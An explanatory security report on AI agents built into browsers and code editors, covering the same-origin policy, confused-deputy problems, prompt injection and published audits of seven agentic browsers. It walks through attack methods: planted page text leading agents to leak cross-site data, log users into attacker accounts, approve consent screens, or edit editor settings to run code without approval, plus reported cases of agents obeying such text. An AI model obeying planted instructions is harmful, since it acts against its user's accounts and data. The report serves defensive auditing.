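# AI Agents Inside Browsers, Code Editors and Operating Systems: Which Host Security Guarantees Still Hold

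## What a host program guarantees and what an embedded agent changes

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It carries out requests made in ordinary language, choosing each action as it goes. Software companies now put agents inside web browsers, code editors and operating systems, which are called the agents' hosts. Hosts are much older than agents, and their designers had web pages, downloaded projects and ordinary programs in mind. A host guarantee is a rule that the host's security model is meant to enforce whatever that software does, for example that one website cannot read another's data. These guarantees don't fit agents well, because an agent often has the user's own access while it reads text that strangers wrote.

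An agentic browser has a built-in or added agent that reads pages and may act on them. Suppose someone is logged in to a bank in one tab and asks the agent to summarise an article in another, on a site they have never visited. Without the agent, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) explain in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the browser stops the unknown site from reading or changing the bank's page and from getting the bank's cookies, the stored data by which a site recognises a logged-in customer. This holds even if the unknown site embeds the bank's page in a frame. But the agent has to read the article, and in some products it can also read and click in the bank's tab under the customer's login. In those products, if something in the article steers the agent, the unknown site gains a route to the bank's page that the browser denies to the site's own scripts.

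### What the hosts promise

The rule that protects the bank is the same-origin policy: scripts from one origin may not read data belonging to another. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as o(w) = (scheme, host, port). When a script on page k asks for data belonging to page s, the browser compares the two origins and grants access only if o(k) = o(s). Suppose the data belongs to `http://news.example.org/today.html`. Four other pages, on the pattern of an example that Wang and colleagues give, show how the check comes out:

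| Page that asks for the data | Scheme | Host name | Port | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `http://news.example.org/archive/may.html` | http | news.example.org | 80 | granted |
| `http://news.example.org:8080/today.html` | http | news.example.org | 8080 | denied (other port) |
| `http://example.org/today.html` | http | example.org | 80 | denied (other host name) |
| `https://news.example.org/today.html` | https | news.example.org | 443 | denied (other scheme and port) |

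Folder and file names do not affect a page's origin, but the use of http or https does. The standard *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains that an attacker on the network can tamper with an unencrypted page, which could then reach into the encrypted one if both had the same origin.

The details of the same-origin policy vary between browser functions, and according to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, there is no single policy. The shared intent is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering in their sessions with honest ones. According to Barth, browsers generally forbid a page to read from another origin but let it send information there, since otherwise even links would not work. This asymmetry matters for agents because the policy does little to stop data from being sent out once it has been read.

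Site isolation adds protection in case the code enforcing the same-origin policy has a bug. Chrome runs pages from different sites in separate processes, according to *Site Isolation*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. A "site" is broader than an origin because it ignores subdomain and port, so `https://foo.example.com:8080` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains that the privileged browser process can also check what each page's process requests, so a page that has taken over its own process still cannot simply request another site's data. Chrome isolates all sites on desktop but only some on Android.

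The browser sandbox protects the computer rather than other websites. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network or functions a process can reach. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* notes that page processes do not need direct access to disk, network or devices, so Chrome runs them without it. An attacker who exploits a bug in a page process therefore still has trouble reaching the user's files.

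All of these browser limits apply to web pages and the processes that run them. Much of the difficulty arises because an agent in the browser's side panel is usually neither.

Code editors have a cruder guarantee, project trust. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, the Workspace Trust setting governs whether code in a project folder may run. According to the current *Workspace Trust* documentation, an unfamiliar folder opens in Restricted Mode, which disables agents and disables or limits the terminal, automated tasks, debugging, some project settings and many extensions. Trusting the folder restores all of these. A malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode and run code anyway, according to the same documentation.

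Operating systems protect files with permissions, which record the user accounts that may read or change each file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that in practice these systems give a running program its user's access. This keeps one person's programs out of another person's private files, but it doesn't separate two programs that the same person runs. Administrators sometimes create an account for a particular program, and separate accounts for agents extend that practice.

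### Whose authority a program uses

This kind of access is called ambient authority. A program has it because of the account or session it runs in, without requesting it for the current task. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program opens a file, it presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account. Browsers have the same trait, which Barth lists among the weaknesses of the same-origin policy. A script that an attacker plants in a page runs with the full authority of that page's origin, however sensitive the page's contents are.

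Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of how this goes wrong. The story, which Hardy calls nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the billing file's name entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

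Hardy found no faulty line in the compiler. The problem was that it ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own licence, and could not specify which one it meant to use for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using access that it legitimately has and they lack. Tymshare's programmers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have a token for it.

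Miller and colleagues describe the fault generally as one party supplying the authorisation while a different party names the thing to access. The bank example fits this closely, because the customer's login supplies the authorisation and a sentence in the article could name the account page.

Removing ambient authority protects an embedded agent less well than it protects a compiler. Miller and colleagues argue that it makes confusion avoidable but doesn't guarantee that a program avoids it, because the program must still use each authority only for the purpose it came with. A compiler can do that reliably because its code fixes which authority goes with which output. A language model makes that choice anew each time, based on everything in its context, including text written by a stranger.

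*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which means that a program gets only the access its task needs. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Under this principle, an agent asked to summarise an article would have access to the article but not to the user's bank account.

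Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system must therefore have a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, a requirement that agents make harder to meet. When an agent clicks a button in a tab logged in to a bank, the bank's server receives a request with the customer's cookies attached. The request may contain nothing to show whether the customer wanted it, the agent misread the task, or text on another site prompted it. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism about remembering the result of an earlier check. Workspace Trust does this, since the user answers once for a folder whose contents may change the next day.

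### Why a model takes data for instructions

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the tool hides a line in their CV telling it to approve the CV, and the tool approves it.

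Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups both attacks with the buffer overflows of the 1990s, as failures that recur wherever one channel carries commands and data with no structural boundary between them. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database cannot interpret the input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, and models are trained to follow instructions wherever they appear.

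The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Nothing inside the model lets a parser separate instructions from data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible if instructions and data share one representation inside the model and nothing enforces a separation between them. The theorem does not cover architectures that enforce such a separation, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks can become.

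Developers can make successful prompt injections rarer by marking untrusted text with delimiters or labels, training models to give such text less weight, and running detectors over it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most current approaches best-effort heuristics and notes that attackers can trick even models fine-tuned to respect the markers around data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports from a security conference in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

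David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is harmful because it leads people to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, which may never come. He thinks the model is better understood as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of this one's confusion, chiefly through safeguards in conventional code that constrain what the system can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* accepts the historical comparison but gives the same advice, to enforce the separation outside the model. Their agreement despite this difference is a fair reason to take the advice seriously.

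David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading the article could do no more than the unknown website could do by itself, which is enough to summarize it.

### Inheriting, weakening and bypassing

"The agent broke the browser's security" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different repairs.

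An agent that runs as the user inherits the user's access. Asked to find last month's electricity bill, it opens the user's webmail with the user's login. No guarantee has failed, since the mail site remains a separate origin and its server has received a valid session. But the same login can also send and delete messages, so an attacker who steers the agent can do those things too. The remedy is to give the agent less access. Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, singles out logged-in sites as the reason a compromised agent can do severe harm in a browser on the user's own machine.

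An agent *weakens* a guarantee when the guarantee comes to depend on the model's judgement. Suppose the unknown site embeds a page from the bank, and the agent can see both. The browser still stops the site's scripts from reading the embedded page, but the agent may copy the customer's balance into a form on the site if the model follows instructions planted there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who examined seven agentic browsers in early 2026, conclude that in such cases the policy's strength is "reduced to the strength of the agent's defenses against prompt injections". This attack works only if the bank lets other sites embed its pages and has fairly lax cookie settings. In the reverse attack, an embedded advertisement takes data from the sensitive page around it. In both cases, a rule that code used to enforce without exception now holds only some of the time, at a rate that may shift with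 the next model update, unless a check outside the model enforces it.

An agent *bypasses* a guarantee when it triggers a host feature that acts with the host's own authority. For example, some project settings in Visual Studio Code contain the path of a program, such as a linter (a tool that looks for errors in code), that the editor or an extension runs. If a team lets its agent edit project files freely but requires a person to approve every terminal command, the agent can change one of these settings as an ordinary file edit. When the linter next runs, the editor starts the program at the new path without approval, because the agent issued no command. Restricted Mode would disable the setting, but it also disables agents, so these settings are active in any folder where an agent can work. The gap would remain even if the model followed the team's rules perfectly. Closing it requires changing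 the host, for instance by treating an edit to such a setting as a request to run code. The audit of code editors covers the editor features that agents have triggered in practice.

Published accounts do not always distinguish between weakening a guarantee and bypassing it. Parker warns that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's influence can create "what is effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Such an agent weakens Site Isolation, because each site's pages are still in their own process and the outcome depends on what the model does with its access to all the sites.

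### Who authorised the copy

When a person copies an account number from a bank's page and pastes it into a tax form, data moves from one origin to another, and the browser does nothing to stop it. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing manual from automated flows. In a manual flow, the user knows about the transfer and authorises it by carrying it out. The same-origin policy is meant to stop automated flows, in which software moves the data without the user's explicit involvement. Browsers have therefore never needed a way to check who authorised a copy, because the person who made it had authorised it.

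An agent can copy data between sites with the same clicks and typing a person would use, but software performs the copying. An agentic browser keeps a history of what the agent has seen, so data from one page remains available after the agent moves to the next. The agent can then type that data into a page from another origin. No script has read across origins, so the browser's same-origin check is never triggered. That check applies only when a script tries to read data, and it doesn't restrict where the data goes afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called that kind of restriction "putting strings on information", and found in 1975 that systems offering it were rare and incomplete. Some browser makers later tried taint tracking, which follows marked data as it moves through a program, but Barth records that it was difficult to implement at the time.

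A flat ban on agents carrying data between sites would remove the need to judge individual transfers, but it would also make the product far less useful. Parker's example of a normal task is to collect ingredients from one site and fill a shopping cart on another. The user asked for that transfer, so it is hard to see it as unauthorised. Wang and colleagues describe a less clear case with no attacker. The user asks the agent to summarise the current page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page embeds a frame from a different site, and the agent summarises everything visible, so it writes the frame's contents into the box as well. In a hostile case, text planted on the destination page prompts the agent to fetch something private from its history.

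The agent does much the same thing each time, reading in one place and typing in another. The cases differ in whether the user's request covered sending the particular data to the particular site, and the browser has only a sentence of ordinary language from which to determine that. A user who asks for a summary of a page hasn't said whether the request covers the frame.

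## Auditing an agent inside a web browser

A browser often can't tell whether a user's request covered a particular transfer of data, so an audit of its agent begins by listing the transfers the agent can make. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, gives a method for doing this. The firm had assessed several agentic browsers and found numerous exploitable flaws. It didn't name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish. Nobody can check the firm's demonstrations against a particular browser as a result, but the method applies to any agentic browser.

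### Sorting an agent's tools by data path

Trail of Bits divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state on the user's machine. Third-party servers run the language model, and data that reaches them has left the user's control. Each website the user deals with is a browsing origin, a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including sites and documents that attackers control.

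A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that fetches a page or reads a file. Tools move data between the zones, and the firm sorts the unwanted movements into four classes:

- INJECTION: text from an untrusted source enters the chat context.
- CTX_IN ("context in"): private data enters the chat context from a browsing origin. If another company runs the model, the data travels on to that company.
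- REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in"): the agent uses data from the chat context to change the user's state on a site or in the browser, for example by logging the user in or adding to the browsing history.
- CTX_OUT ("context out"): data from the chat context leaves in a request that an outsider may observe.

Take an imaginary browser agent with six tools. Sorted by the paths they open, they look like this:

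| Tool | INJECTION | CTX_IN | REV_CTX_IN | CTX_OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a PDF that the user attaches | yes | | | |
| Search the browsing history | yes | yes | | |
| Read an open tab | yes | yes | | |
| Click and type in an open tab | | | yes | yes |
| Open a web address with the user's cookies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open a web address in a separate, logged-out browser | yes | | | yes |

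The history search counts as an injection path because websites write their own page titles. A tool that opens an address with the user's cookies has all four paths. The page may contain planted text, and the cookies load the user's private version of it. The visit may change a login or add to the history, and the address can send data to the receiving site. Running the same tool in a separate browser without the user's cookies closes two of the paths, because it can no longer load the user's private pages or change their logins and history.

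An auditor also has to look at the tools together. INJECTION alone lets an attacker plant false statements in the conversation. INJECTION with CTX_OUT lets the attacker extract the conversation, and adding CTX_IN exposes the user's accounts as well. In the imaginary agent, the tools for reading a PDF, reading one tab and typing into another are together enough for a complete leak, although none of them is enough alone.

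Trail of Bits carried out attacks of all these kinds. After reading planted text, an agent told its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Other planted text made agents send out parts of the conversation. Limiting the agent to approved sites did not reliably stop this, because outsiders can sometimes observe traces of a request to an approved site. Personalised search results revealed a user's location. In another test, a malicious page led the agent to log the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information, believing the account was their own.

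### What the older web attacks explain

Trail of Bits compares its findings with two long-standing web attacks. One is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a website displays an attacker's text without neutralising the code in it, and the visitor's browser runs that code with the site's authority. Similarly, an agent can read planted text as part of a page's content and follow it as an instruction. In persistent XSS, the attacker's code is stored on a site where users post content for each other. The firm reproduced this with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages for the attacker.

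The Instagram case shows that separating origins is not always enough. The user's private messages and text written by strangers share one origin, and Trail of Bits notes that the stolen data could leave through Instagram's own chat. The same-origin policy does not block such a leak because the data stays on one site. Slack, Reddit and Wikipedia also display text from other users.

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a page on one site causes the visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's cookies, so the request looks genuine. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers attach the user's cookies to the agent's requests too. Text on an attacker's page could therefore cause the agent to fetch private data from a different site.

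The firm calls this functionally identical to CSRF, but the agent's version is worse in one respect, because the agent reads the other site's reply as part of its job and can then pass it on. An ordinary forged request can change something on the other site, but the same-origin policy normally stops the attacker's page from reading the reply. The comparison with XSS is also limited, because the usual defence is escaping, which turns the characters of code into plain text. Like the parameterised query, escaping has no equivalent for ordinary language. The old attacks therefore help predict where the data will flow, but are less useful for predicting how easily developers will stop it.

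Private data can also reach the vendor's servers without an attacker. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported a suit about a setting that is supposed to control access to the browsing history in Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser. Two California users filed it on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, including any search terms, after they had turned that access off, according to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026). They say this happened before the user had opened the assistant. No court has tested the allegations, and the complaint doesn't contain Perplexity's side. The browser would make such a transfer without the model, so a list of the tools that the model can call would miss it. An auditor also has to record the browser's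 network traffic.

The inventory should also include the browser's version. Trail of Bits notes that many of these products use a version of Chromium that is missing weeks or even months of security patches. Site isolation and the sandbox depend on those patches. An injection could send the agent to a page that exploits a bug Chromium has already fixed, and the attacker could then take over the browser itself. The firm concentrated on the agents and did not report carrying out such an attack, but comparing the version number with Chromium's current release takes little time.

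### Seven browsers and two test domains

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the latest stable Mac versions of Brave Leo AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT operates the browser. They left out Safari because it could only summarise pages.

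The researchers set up test pages on two domains, each with different facts about which animals a fictional Alice likes. One page listed cats, and a frame embedded in it listed horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice likes, it had read the frame. The researchers ran this test once with the frame on the same domain as the outer page and once with it on the other domain. Another page had one animal in a hidden element, one below the visible part of the page, and one that depended on the visitor's cookie.

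The questions came in three groups. One concerned reading: whether the agent reads frames, other tabs, hidden or scrolled-away text, and the user's personalised version of a page. Another concerned input and action: whether it reads what the user has typed, types for the user, follows instructions on the page, or adds its own JavaScript, the language of web page scripts. The last group concerned the chat, and whether the agent carries a conversation or its history from one tab to another. The main results for reading and action were as follows:

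| Product, early 2026 | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Reads a masked password | Types when the user asks | Injects JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory | no | with permission | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes, if logged in | yes | no |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | no | yes, in Auto Browse | no |
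| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes | yes |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | no | yes, except passwords | no |

Almost none of these agents applied the same boundaries as the same-origin policy. Four products read embedded frames from any site. The other configurations read no frames, even from the same site, which is stricter than the policy requires. Comet's handling of tabs was an exception, as it read a second tab from the same site but not one from a different site. Edge read no frames but read tabs from other sites without asking. Every agent tested saw the page as the logged-in user would.

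The password column is also worrying, because Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could both report the characters of a typed password. A browser shows these characters as dots to hide them from anyone looking at the screen, so both agents were using more than the visible image.

### "Does not" and "cannot"

Roesner and Kohlbrenner worded every question to ask what an agent does, because their tests often could not establish what it can do. A "no" in the table may mean either that the agent lacks a capability or that it has the capability and the model declined to use it. The difference matters for security because an attacker with more persuasive text may change the model's response but can't give the agent a tool that the product lacks.

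Firefox is the clearest case of an agent that cannot read frames. When the user presses a button to summarise the page, Firefox writes a prompt that contains the text of the outer page and doesn't mention frames. The prompt appears in the chat window, so the researchers could see exactly what the model received. Copilot in Edge consistently answered that it found no sign of frames in the page content, which suggests a similar design, but nobody outside Microsoft could see its input. Atlas without Agent Mode looks more like an agent that can read frames but does not. It sometimes included text from a frame in its summaries in early trials, but never in the official experiments. The researchers think a guardrail in the model may explain the change.

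The "yes" entries are much more reliable than the "no" entries. The researchers recorded a "yes" after one success, which is enough to prove that the agent can do the task. After a failure, they tried at least three more times, each in a new chat. If an agent reads the frame in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of failing four times in a row and being wrongly recorded as a "no". This is a minor fault in a manual survey of eight configurations, but anyone who relies on a particular "no" should test it many more times.

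Better still, an auditor can find out the cause by reading the product's list of tools and permissions, or by inspecting the data that the browser passes to the model if the product exposes it. Asking the agent is a weak substitute because agents don't reliably describe their own behaviour.

### From access to attack

Reading across sites is only part of an attack, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete one only for ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. They ran the embedded-frame attack from the bank example on their own test pages, with a simplified prompt injection, and the agent passed the frame's contents to the outer page's owner. The reverse attack, in which the frame targets the page around it, also worked. It is the more realistic threat because advertisements are routinely embedded in other people's pages.

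The researchers found only the preconditions in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. These agents could read the other site's frame and type into a page, but the researchers had no injection that worked on them. They had not tried hard to find one, since they were studying the browsers' architecture. In their basic test, the user asked the agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, and the other three refused, one citing its "security protocols". Atlas's compliance alone wasn't an injection, because the user had asked it to obey the page. The refusals came from the models, so they belong on the "does not" side.

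The Atlas demonstration shows that once the model complied, no other check in the browser stopped the transfer. For judging a host guarantee, this matters more than how often a realistic malicious page would succeed, which the demonstration didn't measure.

Besides reading, an agent with these powers could also act for an attacker. In cross-origin action forgery, text from one site leads the agent to act on another, for instance by filling in and submitting a form there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this possible in the same four products if an injection works. They demonstrated a harmless version with Claude for Chrome. Instructions in an embedded frame led the agent to change the text of the surrounding page, after Claude asked the user to confirm and the user agreed.

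In a later example with a more consequential action, from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026), the user asks a browser agent only to summarise a page about a billing export. A note planted on that page directs the agent to a consent screen on a different origin. The paper reports that such injected text makes agents authorise access that wasn't part of the task. The attacker gains a permission that may remain valid after the agent has finished, and no private data has to leave the user's accounts during the task.

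### Sites that meet in memory

Chat memory can mix content from sites that were never open together. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet about all the animals Alice likes, and it listed seven, drawn from past conversations and from pages they had visited. The browser's same-origin policy keeps pages from different sites apart, but the agent had kept their contents in one store. Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet all used chat history from other tabs in at least some attempts.

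Private information can leak this way if an answer written on one site draws on another. False information can also travel in the opposite direction, even without prompt injection. If the researchers had once asked the agent to summarise a hostile page claiming that Alice likes monkeys, the agent might have added monkeys to the list. Their more serious example is a phishing page that imitates a bank and gives a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the page as a fake when it first reads it, but if the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may no longer be able to tell which of its stored facts came from that page.

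The main problem seems to be that the agent loses track of where information came from. When the researchers labelled two tabs in Atlas and asked about them by label, it sometimes answered with information from other pages. In a University of Washington news item, Roesner suggests that agents mix material from different origins because they revise and compress their memory. According to the same item, an agent might resist a planted instruction when it reads the page but follow it later from memory, once the instruction is no longer linked to the untrusted page it came from. The researchers describe this as a risk and did not demonstrate it. Memory therefore belongs in the auditor's inventory as an injection path, and a test confined to one session will miss this kind of delayed attack.

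### Built into the browser or added to it

Claude for Chrome was the only one of the seven products that users install as an extension in an existing browser. Browser makers had built the other six into their own browsers. Its permission to access content on all domains let it run JavaScript at the researchers' request, both in the main page and inside a frame from another site. Code that runs in a page has that page's authority, so an attacker who controlled such an agent would have roughly what an XSS bug provides, on every site the agent could open. For this reason, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give their strongest warning about Claude for Chrome in their public FAQ, last updated on 15 April 2026.

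OpenAI has since released an extension with similar reach. When a user installs it, Chrome may ask for access to the page debugger, permission to read and change all data on all websites, and the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. Chrome asks only once. After that, OpenAI's software controls what the extension does within those permissions, through finer limits such as confirmation for each new site and lists of allowed and blocked sites.

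A browser's maker can give its built-in agent as much access as it likes, so built-in agents aren't inherently safer, even though none of those in the audit injected JavaScript. Firefox gave its agent almost no access, while Atlas in Agent Mode had nearly as much as Claude. Extensions are easier to audit in one respect, because the user can read a list of their permissions before installing them. The line between built-in agents and extensions isn't always clear. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint against Perplexity describes Comet as Chromium with a bundle of extensions that install themselves, one of which allegedly watches the active tab.

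Agents of both types share the browser with the user's other extensions. In July 2026, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a warning from security researchers that other extensions could push the Claude extension into tasks involving Gmail and calendars. It also reported that Anthropic had heard about the problem several times. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as well as Claude in Chrome, so building the agent into the browser had not protected it. An extension with few permissions could use the access of an agent that has many, which makes the agent a confused deputy for other software as well as for web pages. An audit should therefore include the other extensions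 on the machine.

### The vendors' replies and the price of restriction

Roesner and Kohlbrenner informed every vendor more than 60 days before publication. According to their paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses, OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. Their FAQ lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that hadn't replied, and it omits Perplexity. According to the University of Washington's news item, Perplexity and OpenAI declined, while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Most likely, Perplexity answered after the researchers had finished the paper, and the first "Firefox" in the FAQ should probably read "Perplexity".

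The researchers were reporting that no safeguard beyond the model would stop an effective injection. In declining, OpenAI instead treated the quality of the injection as the problem to fix, which is understandable for a team that sorts bug reports by proven harm.

The safest designs in the audit were also the least useful. Firefox AI Mode, the most limited of the seven and the least risky according to the University of Washington, could summarise the main text of a page but could not compare two tabs or fill in a form. A browser that hides all frames from its agent also hides the site's own frames, so a summary may omit part of what the user sees. Copilot in Edge could combine tabs but could not act on any of them.

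Trail of Bits' advice involves the same trade-off. The firm recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, but concedes that this removes much of the convenience that attracts people to these products. Users can regain some of it by logging in again inside the separate browser, which takes more effort. Both the firm's longer-term proposal for a same-origin rule for agents and Chrome's Agent Origin Sets are meant to limit which sites an agent may use together without cutting it off from all of them.

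Roesner and Kohlbrenner's advice on whether to use these products is not entirely consistent. In the paper, they "would go so far as to recommend that users avoid them". In the FAQ, they ask users to proceed with caution and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited, with stronger security properties. The milder advice fits the results better, since a summary button without tools poses a different risk from an agent that can read passwords.

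### What has changed since February 2026

OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, the only product with a demonstrated attack. It scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and to Chrome, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The desktop app contains a browser with its own cookies and logins, separate from the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A task there starts without access to the accounts open in Chrome, which is close to the isolation that Trail of Bits recommends. But the built-in browser supports logins, saved passwords and extensions, so a user who logs in to everything there will recreate the original problem.

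OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing logins. Both products ask before using a new website, unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. This check covers which sites the agent visits, but doesn't determine whether data from one approved site may go to another. OpenAI's documentation for the two products doesn't cover embedded frames or masked passwords, so an auditor would have to repeat those tests.

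Anthropic now calls its extension Claude in Chrome. The researchers tested its most permissive mode, "Act without asking", which Anthropic has since renamed "Skip all approvals", according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In the newer version of the side panel, Claude by default screens each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. The restriction on banking sites has loosened. The audit paper describes them as blocked entirely, whereas Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude asks permission before accessing financial sites. The side panel now saves sessions, which the user can reopen on other devices. In February the extension did not appear to save conversations to the user's account.

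Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed against the current configuration in internal tests that combine techniques already known to work. The rate is low, but it measures the model and its classifiers, and the audit found that the same-origin policy's protection now depends on them. Anthropic warns that new attacks may fall outside its tests.

Comet's results have become harder to reproduce because, since September 2026, its control of the browser has required "Computer" credits, even for paying subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). A tester without credits could easily record that Comet does not type into pages and mistake a billing limit for a security limit. The entries for Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Brave date from February and need checking against current versions. Chrome's result for typing had already changed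 once during the experiments, when Google introduced Auto Browse.

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues found that existing agentic browsers frequently violate the same-origin policy, both under attack and in ordinary use. In the same month the security firm LayerX announced that it had bypassed the guardrails of six products, including Atlas, Comet and the Claude extension, and made them leak credentials, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The University of Washington audit had found every precondition except a working injection in three products, two of which were Comet and Claude. LayerX used a different attack and had reported it to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so the two sets of results together don't establish a cross-site theft on one version of either product. They still make the refusals in February less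 reassuring.

According to the Chinese trade-press article *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞* (文, 2026), OpenAI fixed Atlas in response to LayerX's report, while Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. Anthropic tried to fix the Claude extension, but LayerX checked the patch and found that the problem remained.

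## Auditing an agent inside a code editor

A code editor has one main boundary, around the project folder, whereas a browser has one around every site. In Visual Studio Code, an agent can start work only after the user has trusted the project folder. An audit therefore has to determine what this trust lets the project do by itself and what the agent can trigger afterwards.

### What Workspace Trust was meant to prevent

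Microsoft added Workspace Trust to Visual Studio Code (VS Code) in June 2021. Developers often download projects that strangers wrote, and an editor may run code from a project without being asked. Chris Dias of the VS Code team gave examples on the VS Code blog that July in which the editor is working as designed. When a developer starts the debugger, the editor may first run a build task defined in the project, and the task can contain commands that have nothing to do with the build. After a small edit, the editor may load a malicious linter from the project's folder instead of the one the developer installed.

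The team had previously added a warning to each risky feature as people pointed it out, which Dias called "a constant game of Whack-a-Mole". Users faced several slightly different prompts, none of which applied to the whole project. Workspace Trust replaced them with one decision per folder. In the dialog, users chose whether to trust the authors, because the editor can't determine whether code is malicious but users may know where it came from.

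The VS Code team first tried to delay asking users whether they trusted a folder. Early versions opened folders in Restricted Mode and showed only a discreet notification. In tests, people ignored it, thought they had broken something, and spent their time troubleshooting. The released version therefore asked immediately, in a large dialog. Trusting a folder allowed its tasks to run, enabled debugging and all extensions, and applied all the project's settings, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code's 'Workspace Trust' Can Restrict Automatic Code Execution* (2021). These features could run code written by a stranger, but none of them would act on instructions written in ordinary prose.

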